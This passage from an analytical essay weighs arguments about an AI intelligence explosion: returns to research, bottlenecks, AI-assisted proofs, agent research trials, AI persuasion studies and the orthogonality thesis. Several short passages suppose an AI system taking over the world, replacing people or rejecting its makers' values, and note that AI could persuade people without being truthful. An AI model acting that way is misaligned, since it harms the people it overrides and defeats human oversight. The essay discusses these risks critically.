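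The third argument concerns bottlenecks. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. In general, if they can speed up a share $p$ of the work without limit, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

AI research could easily contain a step that can't be sped up, such as an experiment that takes a month. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration but a weaker one against dangerous acceleration, since a bottleneck limits the pace without stopping progress. Researchers can also reorganise their work so that they need the slow step less often.

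Thorstad's fourth argument is about physical limits. Chips overheat if too much power goes through them, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect progress in chips to slow down, but they apply much less to progress in software that runs on existing chips.

The last of the five, and the most interesting, is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it. Neil Thompson and colleagues, whose survey Thorstad cites, looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad makes the same point with transistors. The best chips had 3,500 of them in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many,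 but it would be strange to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If so, an explosion in intelligence would need even more extreme growth in computing.

However, whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, rising to 100 to 1 at 800 points and 1,000 to 1 at 1,200. So a program that gains the same number of points every year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

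This weakens the evidence from chess and Go, but it doesn't show that intelligence has grown exponentially. Thorstad can still reasonably ask believers to name a scale on which it has, and to explain why we should care about that scale. One natural scale for self-improvement is how much AI research a system gets done.

### Where the older arguments were weak

Thorstad also finds very little evidence for the optimistic growth assumptions. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by pointing to Alan Turing, whose ability to design machines was only slightly greater than an average person's but whose designs were enormously better. Thorstad makes two objections, both of which seem right. Turing is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, and many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much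 worse at designing computers.

Bostrom's argument has more structure. He divides the effort that goes into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls *recalcitrance*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Let $I$ be the machine's intelligence, and let effort grow in proportion to it. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets the curve that reaches infinity in 18 months by assuming that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, so the machine gets easier to improve as it gets better, and its growth rate is proportional to $I^2$. He reasons that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But as Thorstad replies, the effort had not been constant, and more computing capacity is not the same as more intelligence.

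In the models that economists and AI forecasters now use, research keeps getting harder, yet some of these models still produce an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's case against an explosion would probably succeed if one depended on research getting easier.

### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the idea with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The model starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after another doubling.

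| Doubling | AI researchers | If each doubling needs three times as many papers | If each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, progress fades because the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. In the second, the workforce outgrows the difficulty, and the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

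A single number, $r$, captures this. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. By the $n$-th doubling, the research needed has grown in proportion to $2^{n/r}$, while the workforce has grown in proportion to $2^n$. Dividing one by the other gives the time that the $n$-th doubling takes, which is proportional to

$$2^{\,n(1/r-1)}$$

Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $r = 2$, this factor is $2^{-1/2} \approx 0.71$, and progress speeds up. If $r = 0.7$, it is about 1.35, and progress slows down. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time.

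Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With $r = 2$, software is a thousand times better after 3.3 months, and in the model it becomes infinitely good at 3.4 months. With $r = 0.7$, the first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software is 32 times better after ten months, and later doublings take even longer. Forethought guesses that the best AI systems now improve by about that much in a year from software, hardware and higher spending combined. So even an explosion that faded out could begin with a year's worth of progress at today's rate, without any new chips, in systems that could already do all of AI research.

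The one-month assumption is a guess. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and supposes that millions of machine researchers might shorten this to a month or two. But the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the process would start more slowly.

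### How large is $r$?

Nobody can yet measure $r$ for a workforce made up entirely of machines. It is possible to estimate it for human researchers, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Forethought collects these estimates, most of which come from the research group Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
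| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the crudest. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, and the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so $r$ is roughly $28/7 = 4$. Image recognition is the field in the table closest to current AI, and its uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values at which self-improvement would fade out and values at which it would speed up.

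Forethought argues that these numbers leave out methods of improving a model after its main training, which might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. They also leave out new abilities, which make AI more useful without making it more efficient and might double $r$ again. Including both gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, and part of the progress may have come from the extra chips. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed number of chips.

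At the bottom of that range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long, so the range leaves open whether progress would speed up at all. Its upper half also depends partly on adjustments that nobody has measured. Forethought concludes that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it, which seems a little generous given the evidence. It also concludes that we can't be confident either way, which is clearly right.

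### Scarce chips and slow training

The strongest reason to choose a low value is that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas. A million machine researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Past progress may also make their prospects look better than they are, because each increase in computing power let human researchers invent methods that nobody had tried at that scale, which gave them a new set of easy discoveries.

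Forethought has several replies. Better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If someone could train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Machine researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing.

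The laptop example offers limited reassurance, because by the time anyone could train GPT-3 on a laptop, researchers would want to study much larger systems, and testing those would still take up a large share of the chips. The evidence from GPT-4 is better, although it covers only certain properties of one model. It is much less clear whether small experiments can also reveal entirely new methods.

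The standard economic model can represent this problem. In the version that Ord describes, $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant $\delta$ measures how productive a researcher is. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and it is less than 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. With a fixed number of chips, $L$ is proportional to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many researchers. The rate of progress is then proportional to $A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, and growth is faster than exponential only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

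In this model $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5. If doubling the workforce doubles its output, $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is 2, which means an explosion. If duplicated work and waiting for chips mean that doubling the workforce raises its output by only 41%, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 1. Progress then no longer speeds up, even though ideas are no harder to find.

Slow training runs are the other possible delay. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. Forethought also expects improvements that don't need a new training run, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model. So it thinks slow training would probably delay an explosion but not prevent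 it.

### How long each round takes

Toby Ord's paper shows why the length of a round matters more than most models imply. In the example with $r = 2$, the tenth doubling takes just over a day and the twentieth takes about an hour. The equations allow this because they treat improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, and a system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

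Ord proves that progress made in rounds can reach infinity by a particular date only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on shorten fast enough, since together they take two years. But rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would take forever, so progress could not reach infinity by any date, however large the gain in each round. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the length of a round close to zero, so he expects progress never to become infinite.

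This result is easy to misread as saying that there would be no explosion. One of the rules Ord considers is that a system at level $A$ builds one at level $A + A^2$. Starting from 1, the levels are

$$1,\ 2,\ 6,\ 42,\ 1{,}806,\ 3{,}263{,}442$$

If every round takes six months, the last of these arrives after two and a half years. The curve never becomes infinite, but if those numbers can be taken at face value, it easily qualifies as a singularity in Chalmers's sense.

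Ord thinks a less extreme course is plausible. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, then eventually levels off. This might happen well below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks aren't the best possible design or because nobody has the right training data. Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerous just by going ten times as fast, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same.

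According to Ord's paper, whether growth leads to infinity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can prove it or rule it out. Thorstad made much the same complaint about the Turing example. Near the dividing line, a small error in an estimate also changes the prediction completely. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, which would be easier to observe than intelligence.

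### Software, chips and factories

So far the number and quality of chips have stayed fixed, which makes the calculation simpler but isn't what anyone expects. Forethought's three types of explosion, mentioned earlier, differ in how much of the production process AI improves:

| Type | What AI improves | What is likely to be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the tools around a model | Large training runs, which take months |
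| Chip technology | Software and the design of chips | New ways of making chips, which can take decades |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Building factories and getting materials |

The software loop is the quickest but has the most doubtful returns, while the hardware loop is the slowest and has the least doubtful returns. Forethought cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the type of chip used in AI, though it says these estimates may be too high. Both are far above the dividing line of 1. But some hardware loops are very long. Ord says, for example, that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the finest circuits, could take decades to develop.

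So a software explosion could fade within a year while the slower loops kept going. Progress would then surge, slow down, and pick up again as better chips arrived. The hardware estimates also measure spending, much of which goes on equipment. Machine researchers could replace human staff more easily than equipment or buildings, so a value of 5 or 7 probably overstates what cheap research labour alone would achieve.

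### What AI has done to the pace of research so far

Anthropic's figures are the most direct evidence of how much AI research is already automated. AI does 26% of its research and development, but the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback "not currently strong enough" for an intelligence explosion, and the warning paper published that month reached the same conclusion.

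The formula for bottlenecks shows how these figures can fit together. If AI did 26% of the work in no time at all, and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. It writes much more than half of the company's code, but people may spend the time this saves checking that code.

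By the same formula, the slow pace is only weak evidence against a later explosion. Increasing AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% raises the maximum speed-up only from 1.35 to 2 times, but increasing it from 90% to 99% raises the maximum from 10 to 100 times. Most of the acceleration would come at the end, when AI took over the last few tasks. A company's figures today could therefore be nearly the same whether it was heading for an explosion or would get stuck at 90%.

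We can't use rising test scores to tell these cases apart either. The length of the tasks that models can complete in METR's tests has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. But Ord points out that even an infinite length would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of computer task in those tests. It might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, and AI research may need both.

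## Whether more intelligence would solve scientific and social problems

If self-improvement did speed up, and machines became a thousand times better than people at writing software, this would help a cancer patient only if those machines were also better at curing cancer, or could build other machines that were. The word "intelligence" makes this step easy to miss because it suggests that a single ability underlies all the others.

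One version of Chalmers's argument replaces intelligence with two capacities, $G$ and $H$. $G$ is *self-amplifying*, which means that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming ability. $H$ is any capacity that people care about, such as doing science, making peace or being happy. If people can build a system with more $G$ than they have, then by the same induction as before, $G$ will explode, absent defeaters. $H$ will explode with it only if the two are linked.

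Many psychologists believe that people have a general intelligence that correlates with many different mental abilities. Chalmers points out that even if they are right, abilities that correlate in people may not do so in machines. He calls this lack of correlation a *correlation obstacle*. An explosion in programming ability might bring no matching gain in the ability to solve scientific or social problems.

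### Two kinds of link

Write $G(a)$ and $H(a)$ for how much of each capacity a system $a$ has. $G$ *strictly tracks* $H$ if, whenever $a$ has more $G$ than $b$,

$$\frac{H(a)}{H(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Doubling $G$ then at least doubles $H$. $G$ *loosely tracks* $H$ if, for any level of $H$ you name, there is a level of $G$ above which every system exceeds it. Here are four possible links, with the human level of both capacities set to 1:

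| $G$ | $H = G$ | $H = \sqrt{G}$ | $H = 1 + \log_{10} G$ | $H = 2G/(G+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5 | 1.9998 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 1.999998 |

$G$ strictly tracks $H$ when $H = G$. With the square root and the logarithm, $G$ tracks $H$ only loosely. With the last formula, $G$ tracks $H$ neither strictly nor loosely, because $H$ never reaches 2.

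Chalmers requires strict tracking for the loop between $G$ and the capacity to create systems with $G$. For the link to $H$ he requires only loose tracking, which is enough to show that $H$ will eventually get as high as you like, though this can take a very long time. If $G$ grows by 10% each generation, a hundredfold rise in $H$ takes 49 generations when $H = G$, 97 with the square root and 2,392 with the logarithm. At one generation a year, the logarithmic link would technically still produce an explosion in medicine, but it would take more than two thousand years.

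As with intelligence, the result depends on the scale. Someone could take the last formula and report $H/(2-H)$, which always equals $G$, instead of $H$. The new number would explode, but the patients would be no better off. Measuring $H$ by something people value directly, such as deaths prevented or years without war, is safer.

### Building a system that can do it

The link from $G$ to $H$ can also be indirect. A superb programmer that knew no medicine might still build a machine that was a superb doctor. Chalmers therefore defines $H'$ as the capacity to *create* systems with $H$, and argues that a link from $G$ to $H'$ is enough. For example, he doubts that better designers would be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. He suspects that enough capacities are linked to $G$, directly or indirectly, to make an explosion interesting,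 but he considers this an open question.

This makes the argument easier to defend, but it adds the condition that the designers choose to build such systems. It also works better for some capacities than for others. A machine doctor can cure people whether or not its designer has medical skill, but a happy machine doesn't make an unhappy person happy. And if medical progress is slow because nobody has the right data about living cells, the designer of a machine doctor will have trouble finding data to train it on.

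The same reasoning applies to capacities people fear. Chalmers's examples of capacities that might explode include creating weapons and taking over the world. Understanding how a virus enters a cell helps in designing both drugs and weapons, so a strong link between intelligence and the ability to design one is some evidence of a strong link between intelligence and the ability to design the other.

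Even a small difference in how attack and defence grow with $G$ would matter in an intelligence explosion. Suppose the ability to attack grows in proportion to $G$ and the ability to defend grows as $G^{0.8}$. When $G$ has risen a hundredfold, attack is 100 times stronger and defence about 40 times stronger, a relative gain of 2.5 times for attackers. After a millionfold rise, the relative gain is about 16 times. If the exponents were swapped, defenders would gain by the same amount. Nobody has measured these exponents, and they probably differ between kinds of weapon.

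### What intelligence cannot supply

Amodei's 2024 essay helps explain why the link between intelligence and solving problems might be weak. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much once every plane has one. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way when intelligence is plentiful.

One is the speed of the outside world. Besides cells and animals, this includes hardware, materials and anything that involves communicating with people.

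A lack of data can also limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error is a thousand times its starting size, which takes about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would add another ten days, and a million times more accurately would add twenty. This link is logarithmic, like the one in the table, so a vastly better forecaster would see only a little further ahead.

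Amodei's fourth limit is people, whose laws, habits and governments slow the use of inventions that already work. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. This limit affects cures more than weapons, because a well-behaved AI system would wait for clinical trial results, while a person making a weapon would not seek regulatory approval.

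The last is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects that intelligence will in time make it possible to get around most of these limits, though not physical law. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or run better trials. He cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than decades of careful physics modelling had done. AlphaFold replaces slow laboratory work, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so such advances can depend heavily on data already collected.

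*the engineer as magus* describes the idea behind Amodei's forecast as genius that people could turn on like a tap, and accuses him of confusing artifice with intelligence, as Renaissance magicians did. This seems unfair, since Amodei lists five things that intelligence can't supply. The more doubtful part of his view is how soon intelligence would get around these limits, since his forecast needs most of that to happen within a decade.

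### When people want different things

Some social problems persist because nobody knows how to solve them, but others persist because people want incompatible things. Even a machine with every fact about such a dispute might not find a solution that both sides would accept.

Wars can involve both. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each would lose 10 by fighting, and the winner would take the whole territory. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to gain $70 - 10 = 60$ from fighting. No division of the territory gives both of them 60, so they fight. Now suppose a machine that both sides trust shows them that their chances are equal. Each then expects only 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

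The machine has prevented the war, but it hasn't settled which country should get 41 and which should get 59. If it had instead found that one country had a 95% chance of winning, that country would expect 85 from a war and the other would expect to lose 5. Better information could still bring peace, but the deal would give nearly everything to the stronger side, whether or not that was just.

In other disputes there may be no deal to find. Better estimates won't help if each side regards the territory as sacred and would rather fight than accept part of it, or if one side wants to destroy the other.

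Discoveries can still make some conflicts less important by reducing the sacrifices people disagree about. Amodei expects AI to make limiting climate change much cheaper, which would answer many objections to doing so. But some things people compete for can't become abundant, since only one party can govern a country and not everyone can have above-average status.

Some problems also persist even though people know what to do and mostly agree that someone should do it. Many existing treatments, for example, still haven't reached everyone who needs them. Amodei also worries that some people will refuse useful inventions, as some now refuse vaccines, and that these will include the people who most need help with their decisions. He notes that most people adopt a new technology when they can choose it individually, and that the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective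 decision. This suggests that the benefits of an intelligence explosion would arrive unevenly, with new medicines coming before new political arrangements.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the science in which these limits matter least. It needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. If greater machine ability didn't produce discoveries in mathematics, there would be little reason to expect them elsewhere.

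Unsolved problems are a good test of whether a machine can discover something, but the early claims that AI had solved them were weak. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two such claims from November 2025, both about problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. Harmonic then announced that its system had proved a conjecture open for thirty years. The proof was correct, but Erdős had accidentally left a condition out of some versions of the problem, and the system had solved the easy version without it.

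A year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much stronger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

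The following day, the communities that work on Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

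This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much of it Claude found. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof. By December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem.

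It is less clear whether OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The company claimed in September that it had, reportedly after using 10,000 AI agents and spending millions of dollars. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), many people find the result credible, but it has not yet been formally recognized.

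The link between intelligence and solving problems therefore looks strong in mathematics. It is less clear how much this helps with the problems most people hope to see solved. The Riemann proof confirms many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis was true. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that it has no immediate practical applications.

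### Who made the discovery?

Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Alpöge, using AI tools from both companies. He said OpenAI reached its answer by the same route. Some people accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. The company strongly denies this.

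Such disputes affect how we judge a machine's ability as well as who wins prizes. If a machine turns a nearly finished human idea into a result, it may save a few months or years of work. If it finds the idea itself, it can keep making discoveries after people run out of ideas. The published result can look the same in both cases, so counting discoveries overstates the machine's ability when people supplied the difficult part.

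Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The papers' findings weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

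The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started in directions much like the authors' own, then tested their ideas on small datasets they picked by hand or made up, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent.

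Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the marks weren't close to the borderline, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, failed in much the same ways when the team gave it one of the questions. Developers have since released stronger models, so the results only show what agents could do in the summer of 2026.

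The result is a problem for the idea that programming is the capacity $G$. These agents were good programmers and poor researchers. If building a better AI system takes judgement about which ideas to pursue and when to give up on one, programming ability won't amplify itself without that judgement. In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the approach, and Lean could show whether a step was valid. Most of science has no such checker. (Claude's success also came months later and on a different kind of problem, so these two differences may not explain all of the gap.)

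### From code to useful software

A machine can also do its part of a job well but have little effect on the final result. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a matched event study, which compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers over the same period. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

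*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, reports that at that last stage the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in the total time people spent on apps.

They explain this by weak links. Someone has to decide what to build, test it and release it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with AI effort $a$, human effort $p$ and a weight $w$ on the AI part, this gives output of

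$$Y = \left(w\,a^{-3} + (1-w)\,p^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When human effort is fixed, AI effort is not even a rough guide to output. If $a$ and $p$ both start at 1 with equal weight, and AI effort then grows without limit while human effort stays the same, the first term shrinks to nothing and output levels off at $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$ times its starting level. Even if the AI part has nine-tenths of the weight, output only slightly more than doubles.

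The ceiling would disappear if AI took over the human part of the work as well. According to an MIT Sloan article about the study, the researchers concluded that AI's effect depends on whether it can ease the constraints later in the process. An estimate from today's tools can't show whether future systems will do that. But better software doesn't give people more hours in the day to use it. Total use is an imperfect measure of benefit, since a good app can replace a bad one without anyone spending more time on it.

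### Changing people's minds

If a conflict comes from what people want, a machine could try to change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

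AI moved people about 14 points further than the neutral chat did, compared with about 8 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and about 7 for professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place did not significantly improve their results.

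The difference seems to come from speed more than intelligence. The AI replied in less than a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also barely able to tell when their partner's claims were false. An AI could therefore become much more persuasive without becoming more truthful.

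In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people won't spend 15 minutes talking to a political campaign.

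One conversation with an AI is unlikely to settle a lasting conflict, though people who talk to AI every day might change their minds more. If both sides use the same systems, their efforts might cancel out. If only one side has access, or if the company that supplies the system decides which positions it will argue for, persuasion could end the conflict on the terms of whichever side the AI argues for.

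## Whether a superintelligence would share human values

A machine that could cure diseases or settle wars would do so only if its goals gave it a reason to. A good outcome may therefore depend on whether greater intelligence brings better goals, which is an old dispute in philosophy. On David Hume's view, reason helps us find the means to our ends but sets no ends of its own. A machine that cared about paperclips and not about people need not have made any mistake in its reasoning, and more intelligence would only make it better at getting paperclips. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. (Roughly, he thought that wrongdoers act on rules they could not consistently want everyone to follow.)

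Chalmers thinks this dispute may have enormous practical consequences. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it, and people would have much less to fear.

### From intelligence to morality

The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. An intelligence explosion would produce AI++.
2. More intelligent systems are more rational.
3. A fully rational system is fully moral.
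4. So AI++ would be far more moral than people are.
5. A system that moral would treat people well.
6. So AI++ would treat people well.

An intelligent agent can have irrational preferences. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about any pain he will feel in the future unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at predicting events and planning for them.

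The argument that greater intelligence would make AI++ more rational, and therefore moral, works only if "rational" has a single meaning on which both premises are true. If it means good at prediction and planning, AI++ would certainly be rational, but it is hard to see why that would make it moral. Chalmers also raises the possibility that rationality in Kant's sense includes morality. A system that was rational in that sense would be moral, but more intelligence might not make a system more rational.

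Followers of Hume deny that rationality leads to morality. Even if reason does constrain values, it might rule out strange preferences, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, without ruling out ordinary selfishness. Kant's claim is also only about *fully* rational beings. A machine could be much more rational than any person without being fully rational, and it might become able to overpower people before it became moral enough to refrain from doing so.

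Even a perfectly moral superintelligence would not necessarily share human values, and it might be bad for us. If the value of a life depends on its intelligence, the machine might decide to replace people with more intelligent beings. The philosopher Leonard Dung remarks in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Less drastically, the machine might forbid something most people enjoy, such as eating meat, because it had worked out that the practice was wrong.

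Kant's view would also make later systems harder to control, since a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its makers' values as irrational. Chalmers sympathises more with Hume but says he can't be certain. He points out that discussions of AI tend to assume a Humean design, which keeps goals separate from reasoning. Such designs are possible, but it isn't obvious that every AI will have one, that people have one, or that AI should be built this way.

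### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom makes a claim similar to Hume's but about intelligence, by which he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* is that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine with an urgent goal of making itself stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

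The usual defence is that planning works the same way whatever it is for. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would be doing it for the money, so the example doesn't quite show that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake. But very little of the planning would depend on the money, so a machine that simply wanted paperclips could use the same plans.

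Bostrom also argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. A strong enough desire for something else could outweigh such a belief. A machine could be extremely intelligent without ever forming the belief, or its mind could be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to rule out all of these possibilities.

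This is a good defence, but only of a claim about what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises one well-known defence for arguing only against the view that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals. Even if that view is false, most superintelligences could still turn out decent. Similarly, a brilliant child could in principle grow up to care only about stamps, but this is too unlikely for parents to worry about.

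Experience with children may be a bad guide to machines, though. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different but whose brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Clever people usually have recognisably human goals because they are people, and a machine need not have any of them. The orthogonality thesis means that a superintelligence isn't guaranteed to be safe, but we can't infer from it how likely a dangerous one is.

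### Knowing what is right without caring

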